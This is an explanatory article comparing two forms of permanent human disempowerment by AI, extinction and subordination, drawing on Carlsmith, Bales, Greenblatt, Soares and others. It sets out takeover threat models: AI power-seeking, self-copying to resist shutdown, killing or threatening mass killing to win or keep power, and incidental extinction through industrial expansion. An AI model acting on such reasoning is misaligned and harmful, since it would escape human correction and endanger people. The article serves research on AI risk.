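# Permanent human disempowerment by AI: extinction and subordination compared

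## What permanent disempowerment means

In research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses control of its future to AI systems and cannot get it back. The term covers both extinction, in which every human dies, and subordination, in which humans survive but AI systems permanently decide what happens to them and to civilisation. Much of the writing on AI risk does not distinguish between the two, although an AI could have strong reasons to take power and only weak reasons to kill anybody.

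### How people could lose control

Misaligned AI is AI whose goals conflict with what its developers intended. In a weak system this is mostly a nuisance. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) argues that misalignment is far more serious in a strong system, because power helps with a wide range of goals and a capable planner will tend to notice this. Such an AI could therefore seek power without hating anyone. Carlsmith compares this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to contain it.

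Many discussions assume superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Carlsmith makes a weaker assumption, that AI systems beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand reasonably well what holding power over people would let them do.

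Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the AI systems that matter most. One misbehaving program does not amount to that. In Carlsmith's example, a laboratory that notices its AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can easily shut it down, but correction is much harder if the AI has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. In a halfway state, people cannot remove a misaligned AI, or will not accept the consequences of doing so, and end up sharing power with it. Carlsmith doubts that this would be stable, since an AI with long-term goals would keep seeking more power. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of control, according to *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a September 2026 Axios explainer that also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their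 own.

Humans could lose control to AI in two ways. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power against their developers' intentions. In gradual disempowerment, human influence fades as AI replaces people in the economy, government and culture, without any seizure of power. The boundary between the two is blurry. Carlsmith lists hacking, blackmail and biological weapons among the possible means to power, but adds that an AI could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services.

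In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt does not count it as a takeover if AIs acquire their power through deals with humans and largely keep their side of those deals. Greenblatt also excludes cases where some group of humans controls the AI, such as a dictatorship with an obedient robot army. The paper's estimates of how many people would die therefore cover only cases where AIs seize power.

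Extinction or subordination could happen without a single AI ruling the world. Many AI systems could compete and bargain with each other while leaving humans out. No single person or institution governs the planet today, as Carlsmith points out, yet chimpanzees are still disempowered.

### What makes the loss permanent

The idea of permanence comes from the study of existential risk. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines such a risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom distinguished disasters that humanity could endure from terminal ones, and the size of the harm does not determine which kind a disaster is. A Nazi-style world empire that lasted a decade would be horrible but endurable, because people could recover afterwards. For a single person, Bostrom's examples of a terminal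 outcome are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. Death and life imprisonment are quite close analogies for extinction and subordination.

Extinction is automatically permanent, but calling subordination permanent is a prediction of lock-in, a state of affairs that can sustain itself for a very long time once it exists. Five years into AI rule, people could know that they had lost control, but not that they would never regain it. An AI takeover that killed a billion people but that humans managed to undo after twenty years would not be permanent disempowerment.

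### Where AI takeover fits in the classifications

Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four classes with memorable names:

- **Bangs**: intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster.
- **Crunches**: human life continues, but humanity can never develop into "posthumanity", a far more advanced form of civilisation.
- **Shrieks**: an advanced civilisation does arise, but it realises only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
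- **Whimpers**: an advanced civilisation arises and then slowly and irrevocably loses nearly everything people value.

A badly programmed superintelligence appears in two categories of Bostrom's 2002 scheme. As a bang, it receives a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked the question. As a shriek, it takes over and carries out whatever faulty goals its makers gave it. The scheme therefore already distinguished dying from living under AI, though Bostrom did not dwell on the difference, and the definition of a shriek leaves open whether any humans survive. The definition of a bang is also ambiguous, because a superintelligence that killed everyone would itself be intelligent life from Earth, so on a literal reading such life would not have gone extinct. In a 2013 revision, Bostrom used the plainer labels human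 extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination, the first of which removes the ambiguity by naming the species.

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes three bad futures humanity could get locked into: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), and a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia). Ord gave examples of the last two in an interview with Andy Fitch. In the collapse, a catastrophe ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever. In the dystopia, a "world in chains", a totalitarian regime gains global power and enslaves everyone else. The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, summarises a further division in its entry on dystopia, based on whether none, some,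 or most or all of the people living under a dystopia want it.

We cannot safely assume that every form of human subordination to AI would be an unrecoverable dystopia. Ord reserves that term for worlds with little or no value, while subordination concerns who makes the decisions. People could live long and comfortable lives under AI rulers and have no say over where civilisation goes. They would be subordinate, but it would take a further argument to show that their world was nearly worthless. Ord does treat the loss of control as a grave matter in its own right. Ord told Fitch that chimpanzees are "fundamentally at the mercy of humans", and AI that outperformed people at almost everything could put humanity in a similar position.

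Carlsmith distinguishes disempowerment from catastrophe most carefully. The argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* has six premises. The fifth is that misaligned power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and the sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe. A reader might accept the fifth but reject the sixth, for instance because they expect highly intelligent systems to converge on good values, or the AIs in charge to be conscious and happy. Carlsmith is sceptical of the first expectation, at least where it rests on AIs being moved by what is intrinsically right, but does not try to settle the matter. The later *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which treats Carlsmith's as a leading version of the argument, also lists disempowerment and catastrophe as separate claims.

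The sixth premise is hard to pin down because it depends on what counts as an existential catastrophe. Ord defines one as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and one simple way to measure potential is by the best future still open. But Carlsmith points out that after a takeover, the AI rulers could still choose a wonderful future, however unlikely they were to do so. On that reading, a takeover that leaves people alive may destroy no potential. One could instead measure the expected value of the future, so that very unlikely futures have little weight, but then learning that the universe is smaller than we thought could count as an existential catastrophe. Ord also includes in "humanity" any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to. If some AIs were moral agents, their civilisation might carry on humanity's potential in Ord's sense after all humans had died.

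Carlsmith also requires that the loss be imposed. Sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right, especially if they are conscious and cooperative, but people should choose it knowingly. This condition is easy to apply to a coup but harder to apply to gradual disempowerment, where people might agree to each step without ever agreeing to the result.

### One phrase for two outcomes

It is natural to count extinction as a form of disempowerment, because extinction also ends humanity's power over its future. The philosopher Leonard Dung does so in an argument that *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* cites as a relative of Carlsmith's. He considers humanity permanently disempowered if it can never again determine its own future. Dung thinks extinction is the most likely form, but his argument concludes only that disempowerment will happen, so accepting all of its premises does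 not settle whether anyone survives.

In its large surveys of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts asked for a single probability that AI causes either human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. An answer of 10% could therefore mean 9% for extinction and 1% for subordination, or the reverse. Respondents may also interpret "severe" differently. Two people who both expect AI rulers to keep humans safe and prosperous may disagree about whether that outcome is severe enough to include. Everyday talk of "doom" is looser still. Axios notes that some people use the word to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

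The phrase "permanent disempowerment" is useful if we only want to know whether humans will keep control, because we can then add the probabilities of extinction and subordination together. It stops being useful once we ask what an AI would do with people after taking control. That depends on the AI's motives towards humans and on the resources needed to keep them alive.

### Hard cases

Even "every human dies" needs a definition, because a powerful AI could do things to people that are neither ordinary survival nor ordinary death. Under Greenblatt's definition, the most explicit one, extinction means that an AI takeover causes literally every human to be dead within 300 years. The definition uses "dead" more broadly than usual, and whether someone counts as dead depends largely on consent.

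| What happens | How Greenblatt sorts it |
| --- | --- |
| A few people live on in a shelter or in captivity | Not extinction |
| People agree to have their minds copied into computers, or are fine with it on reflection | Not death |
| AI copies people's minds without consent, and they would object on reflection | Death |
| AI changes people without informed consent until they are effectively different persons | Death |
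| Everyone dies, and AI later creates humans who do not descend from anyone now living | Set aside; the new humans do not count as survivors |
| Well-informed humans decide to die out, or to turn themselves into something very inhuman | Not extinction |

Under this definition, humanity would not be extinct if an AI boiled the oceans and destroyed the biosphere but kept some people captive in a shelter. Subordination is therefore a very wide category, covering both two hundred people in a shelter and eight billion living comfortably across the planet. The philosopher Adam Bales, for one, distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. The time limit also has an odd result. If the captives' descendants die out in year 290 because of the takeover, that counts as extinction, but the same outcome in year 310 does not. Some cut-off is probably unavoidable, since without one any distant end of the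 species might count.

Greenblatt counts people as having survived as computer emulations of their brains if they themselves accept emulation as a way of going on. Nobody has to believe that an emulation really is the same person. People who welcomed the change and now run on computers owned by AI systems have survived by this test, but they are thoroughly subordinate.

Suppose instead that everyone dies and an AI rebuilds humanity centuries later from records. Greenblatt sets aside new humans who are not really "downstream" of people now living. That clearly excludes a population the AI invents from scratch, but it is less clear whether it excludes people grown from stored DNA, who have a causal link to us. If extinction means that every human dies without a continuation they accepted, the scenario would still count as extinction unless the dead had agreed to be continued in that way.

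People whom an AI has altered until they approve of its rule are the hardest case to classify. To an observer they might look like contented subjects, and in Ord's terms their world could pass for a dystopia that everyone in it desires. Greenblatt counts the rewiring as death, so an AI that rewired everybody would have caused extinction even if their bodies survived. I think this is right for a sudden and drastic change, but not for children who grow up under AI rule and learn to approve of it. They have no earlier selves for the AI to destroy, so they are alive and subordinate even though they approve.

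### Two different probabilities

"How likely is extinction?" and "how likely is extinction if control is lost?" are different questions, and people often answer one when asked the other. The link between them is

P(extinction) = P(loss) × P(extinction | loss) + P(no loss) × P(extinction | no loss),

where "loss" stands for a permanent loss of control to AI and the vertical bar means "given". Greenblatt puts extinction at around 25% given a takeover. Someone who shares that view and thinks a takeover 10% likely gets a 2.5% chance of extinction by this path. Someone who thinks a takeover 80% likely gets 20%. The two agree completely about how AIs would treat people after winning, and disagree only about whether they will win. The last term in the formula is not zero either, because people could use powerful AI to build weapons and kill everyone without ever losing control of it.

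Other estimates don't apply to either question. Carlsmith's estimate, about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later, is for an existential catastrophe by 2070 in which all six premises hold, including catastrophes that people survive. Greenblatt also estimates that about half of the people alive at a takeover would die in expectation, which is twice the chance of extinction because many people could die even if humanity survives.

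## Forms of subordination to AI

Subordination could mean forced labour in factories that AI systems run, or a long and pleasant life on a planet that they mostly leave alone. The philosopher Adam Bales makes the most careful attempt to distinguish such cases in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). He assumes that AI systems will seek and gain a great deal of power, and mostly also assumes that they will not care whether humans flourish, then asks what people would lose. Much of the writing on takeover skips this question, as if humans obviously have no power once AI has it.

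### Power over people and power to do things

Power over somebody is, roughly, the ability to get them to do things they would not otherwise do. "Power-to" is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions, and it need not involve anybody else. A castaway who learns to build a boat gains power-to but no power over anybody. *Automatic Authorities* (2024), a chapter on AI and power, uses a wider notion of power over, under which Alice exercises power over Bob if she breaks his arm. The wider notion is useful for thinking about AI because an AI could do a lot to people without ordering them to do anything.

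Power over people does not always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, but with the players' consent and for their good. It would be odd to say this coach disempowers the team. Bales therefore reserves the word "domination" for illegitimate power. He stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate, though one plausible factor is that the holder could use it against the interests of the people under it, or without regard for those interests.

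Domination includes having power over people without using it, which some philosophers count as a loss of freedom in itself. Bales thinks this kind of domination would probably arise once very capable AI systems ran armies and economies, unless some of those systems built institutions to protect people from the others. Most of Bales's paper is about whether AI systems would use that power, which is harder to say.

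Incapacitation is a loss of power-to, in which people can no longer get food and shelter, form social ties or otherwise build good everyday lives. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The loss must be humanity's as a whole, so a world in which one human dictator decided everything would not count. Most people alive today have almost no say in where civilisation goes, so they might find the change hard to notice.

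People could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes such a future and rates human agency on a scale from 0 to 1. Agency here means the practical ability, through institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. Each of Bales's three terms can describe a temporary loss as well as a permanent one.

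### Why AI's gain need not be humanity's loss

A simple argument for human disempowerment goes like this:

1. Whenever one party gains power, another party loses it.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. So others, very likely including humans, will lose power.

Bales points out that the argument switches between two meanings of "power". The first premise is true if power means domination, because nobody can dominate without a victim. But it is false if power means the ability to do things, which is called "power-to". A researcher who finds a cure for cancer becomes rich and can do more than before, but so can the patients.

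The second premise, however, is about power-to. The usual reason to expect AI systems to seek power is that power helps with a wide range of goals, as Carlsmith argued. Money, energy and computers help whether or not anyone else has less of them. Both premises are therefore plausible only if "power" means something different in each, so the conclusion does not follow.

Bales finds two ways to repair the argument. One is to show that AI systems would also gain power over people. The other is to show that their power-to would in practice come at people's expense, even though power-to does not have to.

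### The argument from power over people

The first repair has four steps:

1. AI systems seek power-to, and they succeed in getting it.
2. Power over people would increase their power-to, because people can work for them. It would also protect the power-to they already have, because free people might shut them down or build a rival.
3. So AI systems acquire power over people.
4. They use it for their own ends and not for people's benefit, which makes it domination.

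Suppose an AI hires people at good wages to further its own plans. The workers benefit, but the AI is not acting for their sake. On one view that Bales finds in the work of the philosopher Amy Allen, the AI does not dominate the workers, because they benefit. Bales thinks that it still dominates them and that we should weigh this harm against their gains.

Even if AI systems did dominate people, everyday life might go on much as before. An AI could get labour by paying for it, and could protect itself by keeping people away from a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. Whether it would go further depends largely on the scope of its goals. Bales gives the example of a stock-trading system. Advising on a single trade within the next minute would be a narrow goal, while making as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, would be a wide one.

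An AI that pursues a wide goal as far as it can has reason to extract as much work from people as possible. It also has reason to repress even minor interference, which would slightly reduce what it achieves. It has reason to decide where civilisation goes because it needs civilisation's resources for its own project. A wide goal therefore makes both incapacitation and disenfranchisement more plausible, while an AI with a narrow goal would have little reason to bring about either.

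Many AI systems with narrow goals could each exercise a little power over people, and the total effect might be severe. If seizing control were easy enough, a coalition of such systems might also make a binding contract to take over and serve every member's goals. Bales treats it as an open empirical question whether AI systems will have wide goals.

### The middle range of capability

The first repair works only if AI capabilities fall within a middle range, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. An AI in this range is strong enough to overpower people but still benefits from their labour or is vulnerable to their resistance.

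Below the range, AI systems are too weak to gain power over people. Above it, they could easily rule people but would gain little by it, because they could do every job better themselves and no human uprising would threaten them. People would still not be safe, since an AI that has no use for them has one less reason to avoid harming them and may transform the world for its own purposes. Bales mentions that AI might disempower people for a while and then leave them alone once it no longer has a use for them, especially if its goals are narrow.

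The middle range, in which AI can overpower humanity but still needs it, may not exist. If AI improves fairly continuously, it should pass through this range. But perhaps any system that can overpower humanity can also do without it. Or abilities may develop unevenly, so that an AI is excellent at the things that bring power but still poor at, say, repairing pipes. Current AI looks uneven in this way. Researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, according to Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), yet software agents still hire people to collect parcels.

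We also do not know how long AI would stay in the range. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses standard data on US industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. After five years it would be 32 times as large, while the human workforce would hardly have changed, so human labour could soon become a negligible part of the total. But this growth starts only when machines can do all the work, and the period before that could be long.

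In AI 2027, a detailed scenario by a group of forecasters, humans go very quickly from working for AI to being obsolete. The leading AI directs human construction workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses during 2028, and by late 2029 people realise that they are obsolete. The scenario is an illustration, not evidence of how fast this would really happen. AI's need for human labour and its fear of human resistance could end at different times, since people with nuclear weapons might remain dangerous long after their work had become worthless.

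Bales adds another caveat. The argument is most straightforward if force serves an AI better than trade does, and this is far from obvious.

### The argument from power to do things

The second repair does not need the middle range. It applies even to an AI that neither needs people nor fears them.

AI systems would gain power-to largely by acquiring resources such as land, minerals, energy and factories. Sometimes this leaves nobody worse off, as when a better mining method increases the supply for everyone. But an AI can also steal resources or use up the most accessible deposits. How it uses them also changes the world people live in. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that whoever cultivates land or poisons forests decides "possibilities and burdens for generations to follow". An AI that covered the world's farmland with solar panels would be deciding what people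 could eat, even if it took no interest in them.

How much people would lose depends again on the scope of the AI's goals. A few AI systems with modest goals would need only modest resources and would probably leave enough for everyone. A very large number of them might not, and Bales compares this to locusts stripping a field. An AI with wide goals and the ability to take nearly everything has an incentive to take it, including what people need to live well. If it also takes what they need to survive, the outcome is extinction rather than incapacitation.

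Humanity could lose its influence over civilisation by this route in several ways. AI systems could use their resources to gain power over people, or could leave people too little to build a decent civilisation. They could also outgrow humanity. In Bales's example, people keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a galaxy-wide civilisation. The AI systems have taken nothing that people had, but people have no say in almost everything that happens from then on. Bales accepts that some would refuse to call this disempowerment and does not fully settle whether it is.

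Neither repair shows that radical disempowerment is likely. Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tend to assume that AI systems will be far more capable than people, have wide-ranging goals and pursue power without limit. Bales considers the case for radical disempowerment relatively strong under those assumptions, but finds the existing arguments for them speculative.

### What life under AI could look like

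Writers have imagined forms of subordination that differ mostly in what the AI wants from people. The table applies Bales's three terms to these forms.

| Arrangement | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coerced labour | Yes, in active use | Likely, and severe if the AI has wide goals | Likely |
| Paid dependence | Disputed | No, as long as the payments continue | Likely, perhaps without anyone noticing |
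| Domestication | Yes | Partial: people live in comfort but not on their own terms | Yes |
| Zoo-like reserve | Yes, in active use | Yes | Yes |
| Self-governing reserve, such as Earth | Possibly, but unused | No | Yes, beyond the reserve |
| Comfortable life on a tiny share of resources | Probably, but perhaps unused | No | Yes |

**Coerced labour** requires an AI in the middle range that gains more from force than from wages. Such an AI would have the same motive as past conquerors to work people hard. A wide goal makes this worse because the AI always has a use for more work. An AI with a narrow goal might coerce people for a limited task and take no interest in the rest of civilisation, so disenfranchisement is likely in this case but not certain. Technical progress would undermine the arrangement fairly quickly, since the AI would gain nothing by forcing people to do work that robots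 do better. If it had fed the workers only for their labour, it might then stop feeding them.

**Paid dependence** already exists in a harmless form. On RentAHuman, an online marketplace, AI agents can hire people to inspect a shopfront, collect a package or document an event. In December 2026 the company advertised more than 787,000 profiles, which is not a measure of how many people get work. The workers are not subordinate to AI, because they can turn the jobs down and people can still switch off the agents. Their position would be very different if AI systems owned most of the world's wealth and were the only employers.

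AI 2027 describes how that might come about. Displaced workers move to AI-run industrial zones for very high salaries. Later they have little left to do, and most people either go through the motions of their old jobs or live on a luxurious basic income. Most diseases are curable and poverty has ended, but humanity lost control long before. The scenario puts the last plausible chance of keeping control at the end of 2027, during an optimistic holiday season. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rightly warns against treating all dependence as disempowerment, since people who live on payments from AI but could still change the system have not lost their agency. But once they have nothing to withhold, it is hard to see how they would change it against the AI's will.

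**Domestication** is a much older idea. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the future novelist Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that evolves as people select the most useful designs. The pocket watch, for instance, had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. Butler argued that people are creating their own successors by making machines better at regulating themselves, and that man will one day be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

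Butler expected humans kept by machines to be comfortable, and probably better off than in their wild state. He argued that people treat their animals kindly on the whole because they depend on them, and that machines depend even more on people, who feed them, repair them and build new ones. If all the animals in Great Britain died while the country was cut off from foreign trade, he reasoned, the loss of human life would be terrible, and machines without people would be at least as badly off.

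Despite this cheerful forecast, Butler ends the letter by calling for war to the death against every machine. He returned to the forecast with less sympathy in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), attributing it to other people who are willing to accept "so dishonourable a future".

Butler also saw that the argument for kind treatment is weak because the machines need people only until they can reproduce without them, a prospect that seemed very remote in 1863. In Bales's terms, Butler's humans are comfortable because the machines are still in the middle range.

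The same limitation affects a modern version of the argument, the Mercatus Center commentary *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About*, which holds that domestication is far more plausible than extinction. It argues that without people, server bills would go unpaid, squirrels would eat through the fibre-optic cables and cooling fans would break. People under attack would also sabotage computers and retreat to islands and mountains for generations of guerrilla warfare. An intelligent AI would foresee this and reward loyal humans instead. These are good reasons for an AI without robots to be patient, but an AI whose robots can replace a fan and search a mountain range has much less need to be. The commentary also expects the benefits of an AI-run society to be uneven. Most law-abiding people would enjoy robotaxis and private aircraft, while dissidents, felons and their families would have fewer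 and fewer economic and social opportunities. Incapacitation could therefore affect a minority in a society that looks comfortable on average.

Domestication can also change the animals themselves, as it turned wolves into dogs. AI 2027 ends with bioengineered, human-like creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves". They sit in something like an office all day and excitedly approve of everything the AI does. This is an extinction scenario, because the AI has already killed the real humans. But an AI could perhaps change a surviving human population in similar ways over many generations, by breeding or persuasion. Bales does not count an AI's influence on people's beliefs and preferences as disenfranchisement, but it raises similar worries, since people might keep a vote and use it to approve whatever the AI wanted.

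Humans living in **a reserve** may be captives or may govern themselves. Ariel Conn's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017) summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In one, an all-powerful AI keeps a few surviving humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. They suffer all three kinds of loss. The people in Bales's galaxy example also live in a reserve, but it covers most of a planet and they run it themselves. They can build good lives and a flourishing society, and they lack influence only over what happens elsewhere.

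It is less clear whether the AI dominates them. If it could invade at any time, it has power over them even if it never invades. If they have weapons that can deter an invasion, they may escape domination but still have no say over the galaxy.

**A comfortable life on a tiny share of resources** is likely, according to Vladimir Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, if companies soon build AI that can carry on technological development without people. The argument starts from the way people treat animals. Butler thought that animals fared well because people needed them, and even claimed that meat-eating had added far more to their happiness than it had taken away. Factory farming is strong evidence against this. Chickens suffer because they are useful, as an unintended side effect of producing meat and eggs cheaply. Nesov explains the bad treatment of conquered peoples and lower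 classes in a similar way.

A technologically mature superintelligence would get nothing useful from people, so it would have no reason to put them in bad conditions for the sake of what they produce. An AI with an overwhelming advantage could also protect humanity safely and with few resources, whereas many endangered species are hard to save because protecting them takes a lot of resources or interferes with other goals.

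The quality of life could be very high, because a mature superintelligence would not lack technology or goods. In the long run, only physical limits would constrain it, above all the amount of matter it could reach. Nesov estimates that a civilisation from Earth could colonise about four billion galaxies. If an AI gave humanity a tiny share of these and managed it well, people could have nearly everything that doesn't require more matter than that.

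Humans would still lose a great deal in the long run. With so little matter, none of them could ever grow into a mind as powerful as the strongest AI systems. When resources everywhere begin to run out in the very distant future, their smaller share would also support fewer people or last for less time. Nobody in this world is incapacitated by today's standards, but people who hoped to become much greater than human might consider themselves so.

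Nesov does not think life under a superintelligence has to involve coercion. Humans obey the laws of physics in every detail without having their will overridden, and a superintelligence could make non-coercion one of its aims. The analogy is limited because an AI, unlike physics, could revoke the arrangement. In two of Tegmark's scenarios, humanity is disenfranchised, but people perceive the AI's power differently in each. Under the "benevolent dictator", everyone knows that an AI runs society by strict rules, and most approve. The "protector god" intervenes so discreetly that many people doubt it exists, and they still feel in control of their destiny.

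The step from "no use for people" to "no reason to treat them badly" is the weaker part of Nesov's argument. An AI might value something about humans for its own sake and still be terrible for them. The office creatures in AI 2027 produce nothing the AI needs, and it keeps them only because their approval satisfies some of its drives. An AI with no use for people also has no practical reason to keep them alive, so Nesov has to assume at least a slight concern for their welfare. The argument applies only once the AI's advantage is overwhelming. Nesov places the remaining danger of mass death or extinction in the transition before that point, when people can still get in the way. In AI 2027, the AI kills people to make room for its factories after they have been obsolete and well paid for less than a year.

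## How losing control could end in extinction

The AI in AI 2027 kills people to make room for its factories. An AI could also kill people to win or keep power, in a war with other AIs, or because it wants people dead or changed. Some of these reasons would weaken long before the last person died. For instance, an AI that kills to stay in power gains little by hunting down people in scattered villages, whereas an overheated planet would kill them along with everyone else.

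### The argument from indifference

The best-known argument that AI would kill everyone does not assume that the AI is hostile. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, makes it in *But why would the AI kill us?* The essay considers an AI that does not care at all about people or other sentient beings, and that can pursue its goals better with more resources. To such an AI, people are "made of atoms which it can use for something else", a phrase Soares takes from Yudkowsky.

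An indifferent AI could burn living things for energy to carry out its plans slightly sooner. Speed matters because probes that leave earlier can get to more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach. Soares recalls, without redoing the calculation, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on a square metre in a day.

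Soares argues that an AI able to mine asteroids would still have reason to harvest Earth's biosphere, because it could do both. Earth holds a negligible share of the universe's energy, but harvesting the biosphere is worthwhile as long as it yields more energy than it uses. The AI could also kill everyone indirectly by surrounding the sun with solar collectors, which would freeze Earth.

Soares's other reason is that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first even if people alone were not. The AI could monitor everybody closely enough to prevent this, but people would try to evade the monitoring, and Soares thinks it would be easier to kill them.

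Being useful would not keep people safe either. Soares argues that we keep cows partly because we don't yet know how to turn the same matter into something we want more. Horse numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived, and some people keep the remaining horses because they enjoy having them.

This argument is hard to refute if the AI is completely indifferent to people, but much weaker if it cares about them even slightly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in a comment on Soares's essay that killing everyone might increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, so even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh the gain. Soares replied that the essay was only about a wholly indifferent AI, and that whether an AI would care a little is a separate dispute.

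Christiano also thinks fear of a rival would matter little to a very powerful AI. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to below one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter imagines several superintelligent guards for every person, and reckons they would not need many resources compared with keeping the person fed. Soares may therefore be right that killing is easier than guarding, but the difference could be too small to affect whether the AI kills people. This reply assumes that the AI already has the guards, which an AI in the middle of a takeover does not.

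### Killing to win or keep power

An AI that is not sure of winning has a practical reason to kill people, because they could launch missiles at its data centres, sabotage its power supply or build a competing AI. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* says that killing many people might make a takeover more likely to succeed, or help an AI that has won only partial power to keep it. It also says that failed attempts could kill many people, and that if there are many rogue AIs in different situations, at least one is more likely to benefit from mass death. Christiano adds that an AI might threaten mass killing to make people back down, and then carry out the threat.

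A weaker AI that barely succeeds in taking over could kill far more people than a stronger one that people never had a chance of stopping. An AI with overwhelming power could easily disarm people and watch every laboratory, but a weaker one might have no reliable protection against a counter-attack except to kill everyone who could launch one.

The relationship probably does not hold for very weak AIs, which still need people to run their power stations and make their chips. The danger from this cause should be greatest when an AI can do without human workers but people could still threaten it. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes expects an AI to kill people at about this point because, once there are enough robots, removing people makes the rest of its plan simpler and more predictable.

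Greenblatt is less convinced, partly because human coups are surprisingly bloodless. The evidence supports this, at least for the seizure of power itself. In *Will there be blood?*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin (2019) collected data on deaths in 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Just under half of coup attempts involve any deaths, and earlier research had stressed that plotters have reasons to avoid bloodshed.

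Coup leaders want a country to rule, whereas an AI with enough robots may have no use for subjects. When commenters raised this difference, Greenblatt pointed out that rulers of countries where most of the wealth is in minerals also need very few of their citizens. Another commenter replied that such rulers still have to sell the minerals, and that a massacre can bring sanctions. Those constraints would not apply to an AI that had taken over the world, because it would have no foreign customers.

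Greenblatt accepts that indiscriminate killing might help an AI take over, though it does little to help a human coup. But an AI may want to keep human allies during the transition, and mass killing could provoke a stronger response. In Greenblatt's reading of AI 2027, the AI could gain power gradually, so killing many people early would only have added risk. When it did kill them later, this made almost no difference to its chances of taking over.

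De Bruin also found that coups against military regimes are less violent than coups against civilian dictatorships. De Bruin argues that military rulers can better judge whether a coup will succeed and are more concerned about the damage that suppressing it by force would do. They also tend to fare better after losing power, so they have less reason to fight to keep it. Coups led by senior officers involve less bloodshed than those led by junior officers and enlisted men.

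If this carries over to AI, people might give up quickly once they saw that they had lost. But they would probably find it harder to judge an AI's strength than generals find it to judge each other's. They would also have more to lose than a deposed general, unless the AI could convince them that it would treat them well. Both factors would make people fight longer. The coup data show that seizing power need not involve mass killing, but several of the reasons that restrain human plotters would not restrain an AI. Also, De Bruin's figures cover violence during coup attempts, so they are little evidence of how the new rulers treated people afterwards.

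This cause seems more likely to lead to billions of deaths than to extinction. Greenblatt asks how much an AI's chances would improve if it killed 90% of people rather than 30%, and the same question applies to killing the last few thousand survivors. Survivors without electricity or chip factories could not build a rival superintelligence. Unless the AI was extremely cautious, it could stop killing once organised resistance was impossible.

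### By-products of industrial expansion

An AI that has already taken control might still kill everyone through industrial expansion, the very fast growth of AI-run factories, power plants and computers. It would not have to intend to kill anyone. It could take the land people farm, poison the air or make the planet too hot. Greenblatt expects industrial expansion would kill everyone by default if the AI had no motive to keep people alive. Christiano considers a ruined climate much more plausible and much more important than Soares's scenario, in which the sun is blocked.

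Waste heat is the easiest of these by-products to calculate, because almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Earth can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space. The power a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so its temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it has to get rid of. Balbi and Lingam's *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) applies this to planets with growing technological civilisations. If S is the sunlight that Earth absorbs and W is the waste heat, then

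T = 255 K × (1 + W/S)^(1/4),

where 255 kelvin is roughly the temperature at which Earth would radiate as much as it absorbs from the sun. The real surface is warmer because of the greenhouse effect.

Sunlight arrives at about 1,360 watts per square metre, and Earth reflects 30% of it. Earth therefore absorbs about 238 watts per square metre, averaged over the whole globe, day and night. Its surface area is 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, so S is about 1.2 × 10^17 watts. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, the world's energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 2 × 10^13 watts. Humanity's waste heat is therefore about one six-thousandth of the absorbed sunlight, and by the formula it warms Earth by only a hundredth of a kelvin.

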